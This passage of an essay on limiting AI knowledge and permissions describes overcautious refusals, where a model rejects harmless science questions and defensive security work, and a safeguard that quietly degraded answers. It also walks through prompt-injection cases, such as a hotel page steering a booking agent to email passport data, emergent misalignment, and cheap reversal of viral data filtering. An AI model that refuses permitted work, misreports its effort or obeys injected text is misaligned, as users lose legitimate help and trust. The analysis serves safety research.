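Shah accepts that a STEM AI only somewhat more capable than people might be the safer choice, because it would need knowledge of people to deceive them. He finds the idea more frightening for far more capable systems. Such a system might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control them. It might learn very quickly, so its ignorance would protect people only while it had no way to study them.

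These systems may also be unable to do enough. Most useful work depends on what people want, and every detail of what they want is information about them. If there are 1,024 possible plans, ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts about people's preferences are enough to identify the right one. A system that has only three of those facts still has 128 plans to choose from.

Garrabrant replies that a few technical achievements might matter enough on their own. His example is reliable brain-scanning technology, though he can't say how a STEM AI would develop it. Both he and Shah think the approach is unlikely to work. Garrabrant still wants people to pursue it, largely because he is pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah would put the effort into overseeing systems that do model people.

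### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes getting general usefulness from many systems that each do a limited job. One would translate documents, another would design engines, and others would develop new services on request. Sotala (2020) defines such a service as one that does a particular task with a fixed amount of time and resources and produces a limited output. A translation service, for instance, receives a document, returns it in another language and stops.

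Unlike a STEM AI, a service can know a great deal about the world. A system that translates chemistry textbooks very well needs to understand some chemistry, and Drexler sees no danger in that knowledge by itself. He limits the task rather than the knowledge, and gives two reasons to expect the system's abilities to stay limited too.

One reason is that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. He allows that a system can infer some things it was not told, but he thinks no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone, without any language. The limit also holds across a network of services, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have.

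His other reason is efficiency. Developers want the best performance for the least computing power, so he expects training to leave out abilities that need a lot of computing power and don't help with the task. A translation system, for example, would have no skill at steering cars.

The argument from efficiency fits a 2019 translation system better than a modern language model. Knowledge of nearly every subject helps a model predict text of every kind, so very little is irrelevant to the task. Four years after his proposal, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. A company can use a general model to provide a service that does only one job, but the software around the model is then what limits the service, and the model keeps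 its other abilities.

Dividing work among separate services makes it easier to monitor. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production and calls on other services for cooking and delivery. If it also called on a service for synthesising neurotoxins, the call would trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how any of the components worked.

Although each service is limited, Drexler intends the full collection to be as general as any single AI, and he acknowledges that people could use it to cause harm or build a dangerous agent. Connected services might also behave like an agent without anyone designing them to. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, so a developer would have to keep examining the whole system as it grew.

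### Understanding without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with agency, which they describe as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They say a developer could make an agent less dangerous by confining its knowledge to one field, reducing the range of actions it can take, letting it plan only a short way ahead, or having another AI check its actions.

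Their own proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. To keep goals from emerging, they would make the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, so the system would get no reward for changing the world to make its predictions come true.

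People could use a Scientist AI for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. The risk limit would have to account for how often the agent acts. With a limit of one in a million per action, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, could have about a 1% chance of causing harm each day.

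A Scientist AI would know a lot about people, since part of its purpose would be to explain their behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant want. The proposal is not motivation-agnostic, because the system's safety depends on its having no goals of its own. If training went wrong and produced a hidden goal, the system would already have the knowledge it needed to manipulate its users.

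A user can also pursue their own goal with a system that has none. Someone could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans is to start an epidemic, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues suggest using predictions to design experiments in much the same way, which would help a vaccine researcher. A public version of the system would need some restriction on its knowledge or on the questions it answers.

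### Game engines and protein-structure predictors

The clearest examples of narrow skill come from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go using only the rules and games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. Shah, though doubtful about STEM AI in general, accepts AlphaFold as an example of superhuman scientific work by a system that doesn't model people.

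Neither system has shown any sign of general ability. Each move AlphaGo Zero makes is a choice among 361 points on the board and a pass, so it carries at most about 8.5 bits of information. AlphaGo Zero could not explain how to culture a virus, whatever the prompt, because it has never had any information about viruses and has no way to write an explanation. An evaluator can be confident of this without knowing anything about the system's goals, so the inability argument is about as strong here as it gets.

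That confidence doesn't carry over to a STEM AI. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and protein-structure prediction has measured structures to learn from. A system that had to solve open problems across all the sciences would need much broader training, which might produce the general reasoning that AlphaGo Zero didn't need. Success in one closed domain is therefore weak evidence that a system trained on twenty would stay within them.

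A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own domain. A protein model might help someone design a more harmful virus, even though it can't manipulate a guard.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. Their developers usually publish the weights, so anyone can train them further. To make their models safer, the developers of two biological models left viruses out of the training data. Evo 2, which learned from DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The omission made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse with other proteins.

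In 2025, James Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning had restored.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a smaller design, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms (4.8%).

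The researchers used three tests. In the first, the model filled in hidden amino acids. In the second, it ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory results on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the third, they used the model's internals to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. The table shows how much filtering lowered scores on viral proteins and how much fine-tuning it took to reverse the drop. The figures come from the two widest filters. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

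| Weights | Fall in mutation score | Fall in contact score | Compute to restore filling-in | Compute to restore mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Not significant | No material fall | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 points | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 0.068 | 1.7 points | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs |
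| 3 billion | 0.124 | 2.8 points | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs |

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore did little to reduce the models' usefulness, except for people who study viruses.

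The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. The largest model's mutation score fell by 0.342 on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. The retrovirus tests account for more than half of the total fall. By this measure, a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from filtering out every virus. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering tended to lower scores most where the unfiltered model did best, and that model did best on retroviruses.

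The protection was also cheap to remove. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance in 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI processor, and cost $47 to $79. Pretraining that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate from its size and training data, and undoing the filter took at most about 0.4% of that compute. Restoring the 650-million-weight model's performance on the viruses that the researchers class as pathogens of concern would cost about $6 at the same rates.

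Larger models needed more fine-tuning, both in absolute terms and relative to their pretraining. In language models, by contrast, Rathi and Radford had found that fine-tuning shrank relative to pretraining as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to about $8,000, which many laboratories could afford.

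As with filtered language models, the attacker has to supply the missing data. That is a weak barrier for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Restricting access to the data might work better. In models with 650 million weights, removing some viral families from the training data mostly harmed performance on those families, so what the models learned from the remaining viruses didn't make up for the loss.

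Permitted data could make up for part of the loss from filtering. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a second set of viral tests, the training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead by 0.091 on the first set. This is a modest version of what Bostrom suspected of an AI trained only on peptide chemistry, though this system has no apparent goals.

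The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. It also trained the models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped. None of the tests measures how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Narrow fine-tuning of a general model

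Fine-tuning an existing general model for one job is much cheaper than training a narrow system from scratch. The fine-tuned model still has most of the general model's knowledge, even though it may look like a narrow system. The fine-tuning can also affect its behaviour on tasks far outside that job.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

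GPT-4o's pretraining data included plenty of stories about hostile machines, so it could have written one before the experiment. The insecure code taught it nothing about enslaving people. In a control experiment, the model was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the user in each example gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was much the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

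Emergent misalignment is therefore mainly evidence about dispositions. It doesn't show that a system trained only on Go or proteins would develop unexpected abilities, because such a system hasn't learned human behaviour that training could bring out. It matters more to a company that fine-tunes a general model to review contracts and then treats it as a narrow system. The model can still answer questions about virology, and tests on contracts won't show whether the fine-tuning has changed how it answers them.

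## Limited permissions: security designs and the record of deployed agents

A company that wants a general model to do one job can leave the model's knowledge intact and limit what it can access. Security engineers have restricted ordinary programs this way for more than fifty years. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, reservation agents can book and cancel seats for passengers they can name, but cannot print the list of everyone with a reservation, so a police request for that list has to go to a manager.

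An AI agent's privileges are the files, accounts, network addresses and tools it can reach. A developer can set finer limits than these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools the agent sees, checking whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, and restricting the inputs it gives that tool, such as a recipient or an amount of money. The developer can also limit how much of the tool's result goes back to the model and what authority a helper agent receives.

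Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles make least privilege work in practice. One is to check every access, including during start-up and maintenance, and the other is to forbid everything that is not on a list of allowed actions. Mistakes in such a list are easier to notice, because they usually block something legitimate and somebody soon complains. If the list is of forbidden actions instead, a mistake lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it.

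### Checks that do not consult the model

An operating system can deny an agent access to a file whether the model is honest, hostile or influenced by a web page it has just read. Enforcement by software outside the model is therefore the strongest candidate for motivation-agnostic safety. Limits on permissions are also easier to check than limits on knowledge, because a developer can read a list of permissions, while a model can deliberately underperform on a test of what it knows.

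The alternative is to give the agent broad permissions and trust it to use them well. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested this with 50 attempts to hijack agents with real tools. The attempts succeeded about 91% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79% against agents that planned first. Such attacks often use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. This can work because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should obey from text they should only read.

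In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means the agent can affect the outside world only through a monitor, and nothing the monitor refuses takes effect. Authorization means letting the right actions through. If the monitor is sound and cannot be bypassed, confinement holds even for a fully adversarial agent. Hempel and colleagues claim no such guarantee for authorization, because it depends on what the user intended.

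Neither property covers harm done by the agent's written answer alone, such as advice on growing a virus.

### An agent that books travel

Suppose a developer builds an agent to book business trips and follows the rule of least privilege. The agent can't run programs, open the traveller's other files or reach the company's accounts. It has only these permissions:

| Permission | Reason |
|---|---|
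| Read travel websites | To compare flights and hotels |
| Read the traveller's calendar | To find suitable dates |
| Read a stored passport and payment card | To fill in booking forms |
| Make bookings of up to $1,000 each | To book the trip |
| Send email | To ask hotels questions and send the itinerary |

Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they can let an agent do something nobody authorized. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a sentence telling booking agents to email the guest's passport details to a certain address for verification. The agent may read the page, read the passport and email the details to a stranger, using only actions it was allowed to take.

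The same thing can happen without an attacker. An agent told to find the best price might book refundable rooms at twelve hotels while it waits for a discount. At $900 each, every booking would be under the limit, but together they would put $10,800 on the card.

The developer can fix both problems by capping total spending and restricting email to approved addresses, but then the agent can't ask an unfamiliar hotel about late check-in. Other combinations of tools may still cause problems, and there are many to check. The 28 tools in the travel tasks of a benchmark described below can form 3,276 groups of three. A goal-directed system seeking more money or access would have a reason to look for combinations that would help it get them.

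### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this general problem the confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

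The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler's code did what its programmers intended. The failure occurred because the compiler acted with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using. In the travel example, the agent uses the traveller's authority to read the passport and send email, but it takes the address from the hotel's page.

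Adding rules did not help Hardy's colleagues much. Each new permission made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

His solution was to replace file names with what security engineers call capabilities, which are permissions rather than abilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

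### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a Google DeepMind paper in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how CaMeL works.

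Suppose a traveller asks the agent to book the hotel that a colleague recommended in her last email, and to send her the confirmation. A privileged model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has a separate, quarantined model extract the hotel's name and the colleague's address, makes the booking and sends the confirmation. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can only return those values.

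The privileged model fixes the order of the steps, called the control flow, before either model has read the email. A hidden instruction in the email therefore can't add a step that sends the passport. But it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which Willison's original proposal did not protect against. CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Any value computed from the email keeps the email's label.

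Ordinary software runs the program and checks the labels before each use of a tool. A policy might allow the agent to send email to addresses the user has already approved, and require the user's confirmation for any others.

CaMeL protects mainly against outsiders. If the privileged model itself had a harmful goal, it could write a harmful program, and separating the two models would not help. Only the policies on tools could stop that program, so only they can support a claim that the system is safe whatever the model's goals are.

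### What CaMeL costs

Early accounts of CaMeL were favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with "comparable task performance". Later measurements found a larger drop in task performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on 112 professional tasks, using five language models. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL's policies were turned off in these tests, so the drop came from fixing the plan in advance.

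Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Turning policies on cut the share of tasks completed from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with the other. There were only 16 different tasks, so these figures are rough. But *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar result on the full benchmark, where an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59.

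Some of CaMeL's low attack success rates may partly reflect inactivity, since an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 cases in which CaMeL resisted an attack but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent had used its tools at most twice. The language model in that study often failed to write a valid program, so a model that programs better might have done more.

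Even with better models, security restrictions will still block some legitimate tasks. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. The software must block the payment unless it treats the file as trusted, in which case anyone who can alter the file can redirect the money. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark some data as trusted before reading them. With one model, this raised the completion rate from 62.5% to 75%. Across all three models they tested, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving a file that told the agent whom to pay.

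### Permission systems in 2026

KAIROS, the system that Hempel and colleagues built, puts the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is isolated from the real one. Every lasting file change and every network request must cross the boundary, where a monitor checks it, whether it comes from an approved tool or a program the agent has just written. The monitor allows or refuses clear cases under a written policy. It holds many doubtful cases while the agent continues working with a temporary copy of the files, and a second language model or a person decides later, when the consequences are easier to see.

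On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the defense. Each check took about two milliseconds.

The result is impressive, but it depends on the second language model's judgement. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse everything the policy didn't clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. They also assumed in their tests that an agent following hidden instructions doesn't disguise the data it handles, and they promise only confinement against an agent that does. The 2.7% therefore measures protection against prompt injection, and a system with its own reasons to deceive the monitor might succeed more often.

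Another approach is to give the agent different permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on invented office tasks covering six departments and 15 permissions. Limiting agents to what their department might need cut total exposure, weighted by each permission's risk, by 27.9%. When a small language model also read each task description and predicted which permissions it required, the reduction rose to 84.4%.

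The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, whereas Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10%. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts every withheld permission as a gain, including those the agent needed. The small model reads the task before the agent starts, so the agent can't argue with it, but someone who can alter the task description can still obtain extra permissions.

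### Dividing permissions among agents

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend requiring two keys for important actions, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. A developer could give one agent access to hotel websites and another access to the passport, so that neither could leak the passport alone. *AuthorityLens* (2026) warns that adding agents has this effect only if authority is divided so that several agents have to act together.

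Agents that are secure individually can still form an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate them. The coordinator passed a summary of the database to the messaging agent as part of its instructions. The other two agents had treated the text in that summary as untrusted data, but the messaging agent took it as a trusted request and, as a confused deputy, emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

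They fixed this with a separate channel for data between agents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channel. On the professional tasks, the separate channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

GPT-5.5, one of the undefended models, also resisted every attack in this test. This result is evidence about the model's behavior. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large trial.

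### What the guarantee assumes

Somebody has to configure the permissions correctly. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested an external gate that lowered successful attacks on banking tasks from 4.3% to 0.5%, while task completion fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The three attacks that got through all changed a password, which the gate's rules did not cover. The gate also checked fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". If the gate had rejected every field it did not recognise, as Saltzer and Schroeder advise, the first legitimate email would have exposed the mistake.

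The software must also be sound. Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracked its labels, including one that marked untrusted text as trusted when a program inserted it into a longer sentence. They wrote their own system so that a computer could check a proof of its security properties. The proof covers the software that runs the agent, but a developer still has to label the sources of data correctly. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent can't break out of its virtual machine, though they cite recent incidents as evidence that agents can compromise infrastructure far beyond their tasks. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems.

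Saltzer and Schroeder knew in 1975 that this kind of assurance is hard to get, because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement and a designer has to show that they have anticipated every threat. Attempts to break into many general-purpose systems of the time had all succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping the protective software small enough for people to inspect line by line. Such inspection is at least feasible for a monitor, but not for a language model.

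A list of current permissions also doesn't show everything an agent can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could open a file, an administrator has to check whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Likewise, an agent that can edit its own settings has more authority than those settings show.

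People can change the settings too, and an agent may ask them to. If an office gave its agents 100 tasks a day and Noyan's error rate held, about 21 of those tasks would lack a permission they needed. Someone would have to approve each request or let the task fail. The CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue, and Willison explains that people who see too many requests may start approving everything. They could also stop the interruptions by granting wide access permanently, which would make the agent more useful but remove most of the protection.

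## Evidence from releases on what restriction costs and gains

In experiments, filtering removes some of a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and permission systems reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much legitimate use it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*.

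They describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the necessary capabilities and uses them to do harm, and other people then respond. Societies mostly act late in the chain, by investigating and punishing crimes, because they have more facts by then. If a user asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a network, the developer often can't tell whether the user is a thief or works for the network's owner. Restricting the capability affects both equally, so it tends to block more legitimate use than a later response would.

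Some capability restrictions are blunter than others because they depend less on the request and the user. A developer who filters virology out of the training data does so before anyone has asked a question, so every user gets a model with the same gap in its knowledge. A classifier can block some requests and allow others, and an access programme can also vary permissions by user.

Anderljung and Hazell think developers have a good case for restricting a capability when later measures won't be enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse. One of their examples is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2021, two researchers reversed that setting and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The damage from a chemical weapon is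 hard to limit once someone has released it, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such programs on the developer's servers, filtering out highly toxic results, and approving exceptions for people who work on countermeasures. They accept that some attackers would build their own version, since MegaSyn's creators used only public data and software.

### A ledger for virology

To compare the gain with the cost, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

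harm avoided ÷ use lost = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of the legitimate value it destroys. (One sentence in the paper inverts this ratio, but the equation uses it this way.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm.

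The following example uses invented figures to show how to calculate the Value Ratio. Suppose 100,000 people a year have legitimate virology questions for a model, and its answers are worth $200 to each of them. Ten others each want to start an epidemic that would do $10 billion of harm, and the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The legitimate use is worth $20 million and the expected harm is $10 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.5.

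| Restriction | Legitimate users served | Legitimate users refused | Value lost | Harm avoided | Harm avoided ÷ value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No virology in the model | 0 | 100,000 | $20 million | $10 million | 0.5 |
| Broad classifier | 70,000 | 30,000 | $6 million | $9 million | 1.5 |
| Broad classifier, with access for verified users | 85,000 | 15,000 | $3 million | $8 million | 2.7 |

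The classifier stops nine of the ten attackers. Verification restores access for half of the refused users, and for one attacker with a false identity. Leaving out virology has the worst result, even though the example generously assumes that it stops all ten attackers.

The ranking depends on how much the model helps an attacker. If it raises an attacker's chance of success by less than about 1 in 27,000, none of these restrictions has a net benefit. Verified access has the largest net benefit from there to about 1 in 3,300, the classifier without exceptions from there to about 1 in 700, and leaving virology out altogether above that. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, a tenfold error in either direction would change the best choice, and I doubt that anyone can estimate the real figure more accurately than that.

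### One model, several levels of access

The largest developers have mostly chosen something like the bottom row. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Classifiers screened Fable's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. These users got a weaker answer instead of none, which reduced the value lost to the restriction.

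Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With the safeguards off, the model produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on flaws in Firefox. Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers consistently trigger and Opus 4.8 completes the tasks instead.

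OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

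Figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, show how much difference such tiers can make. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A specialised version for approved users responded to 95%. A middle tier, which gives defenders Sol without its system-level guardrails, responded to only 2%. Sol's refusals therefore seem to come mostly from its own training, so this part of the restriction is not motivation-agnostic.

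Both companies kept the dangerous ability and limited its use. Frontier developers say they filter some harmful material from pretraining, but neither company was willing to give up advanced cyber skills, and Anthropic was also unwilling to give up advanced biology.

One reason is money, as Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a more public-spirited reason, that biology and medicine are where AI could do the most good. I don't think either company's choice is strong evidence about the best trade-off for everyone else, because a company that removes an ability loses the sales, but if it keeps the ability and somebody starts an epidemic, other people bear most of the harm.

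The developers may also not know how to remove these abilities. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. A developer who wanted to remove that ability by filtering training data would first have to work out which documents had produced it.

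### Wrongful refusals

Complaints about Fable 5 began as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, says in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. CyberScoop reports that other security researchers said in an open letter that people in their field could not get the model to do basic defensive work.

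Anthropic had expected this. It says it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier for everyone else. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The average hides large differences in how much refusals lower scores on individual tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and then with each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37% of those questions, though the exam is harmless.

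The measured loss in programming is smaller. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap, though some of it could be chance.

Anthropic has since narrowed its classifiers. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. If the new classifier still catches everything dangerous, at least that share of the original fallbacks were for requests that the company now considers acceptable. But the September announcement applies the 85% only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which would support a weaker conclusion. Neither statement gives the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards still stop, which is needed to compare the costs and gains of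 restriction.

In August, Fable was still sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company explained that a better classifier won't fully solve this, because a legitimate request could look much like an attacker's. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. An access programme can help, but the first participants in Anthropic's were all in the United States.

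In cybersecurity, people disagree about which refusals are wrongful. Soon after the launch, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to it. Amazon had found a way to make the model write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) explains that security teams often use these programs to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work.

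Anthropic drew a more useful line for Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Using this difference to separate the two groups raised the Targetedness Ratio and helped reduce cyber interventions per session by about 60%. The rule still blocks defenders who have to check a supplier's program without its source code.

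Users mind hidden restrictions more than visible ones. Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its help with some AI research without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either do what it is asked or say that it won't. The harm from such a measure extends beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who gets a poor answer may now wonder whether it was deliberate.

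Some customers can leave if they object to a restriction. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If customers move to a less careful developer, Anthropic loses revenue and the restriction prevents less harm.

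### The economic case for general agents

A narrow or passive system would need fewer of these safeguards, but it might not sell. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern considered the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information while people approve and carry out every action. He argued that agents would be more valuable because they don't have to wait for a person. He also expected agents to learn faster than tool AIs and become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

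*Tools want to become agents* argues that a good enough tool AI, when asked for the best plan to achieve a goal, may recommend letting the AI itself carry out the work. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* adds that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it.

One reply to Gwern is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, so the agent can be a thin layer on top of a large passive model. This described the systems of the early 2020s quite well, but less so now that OpenAI also uses large reinforcement learning runs to develop versions of Astra.

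I think the better reply is that there are many options between only giving advice and acting without limits. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell far too quickly for a person to approve each trade, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do. Gwern's argument is strong against requiring a person to approve every action, but much weaker against least privilege.

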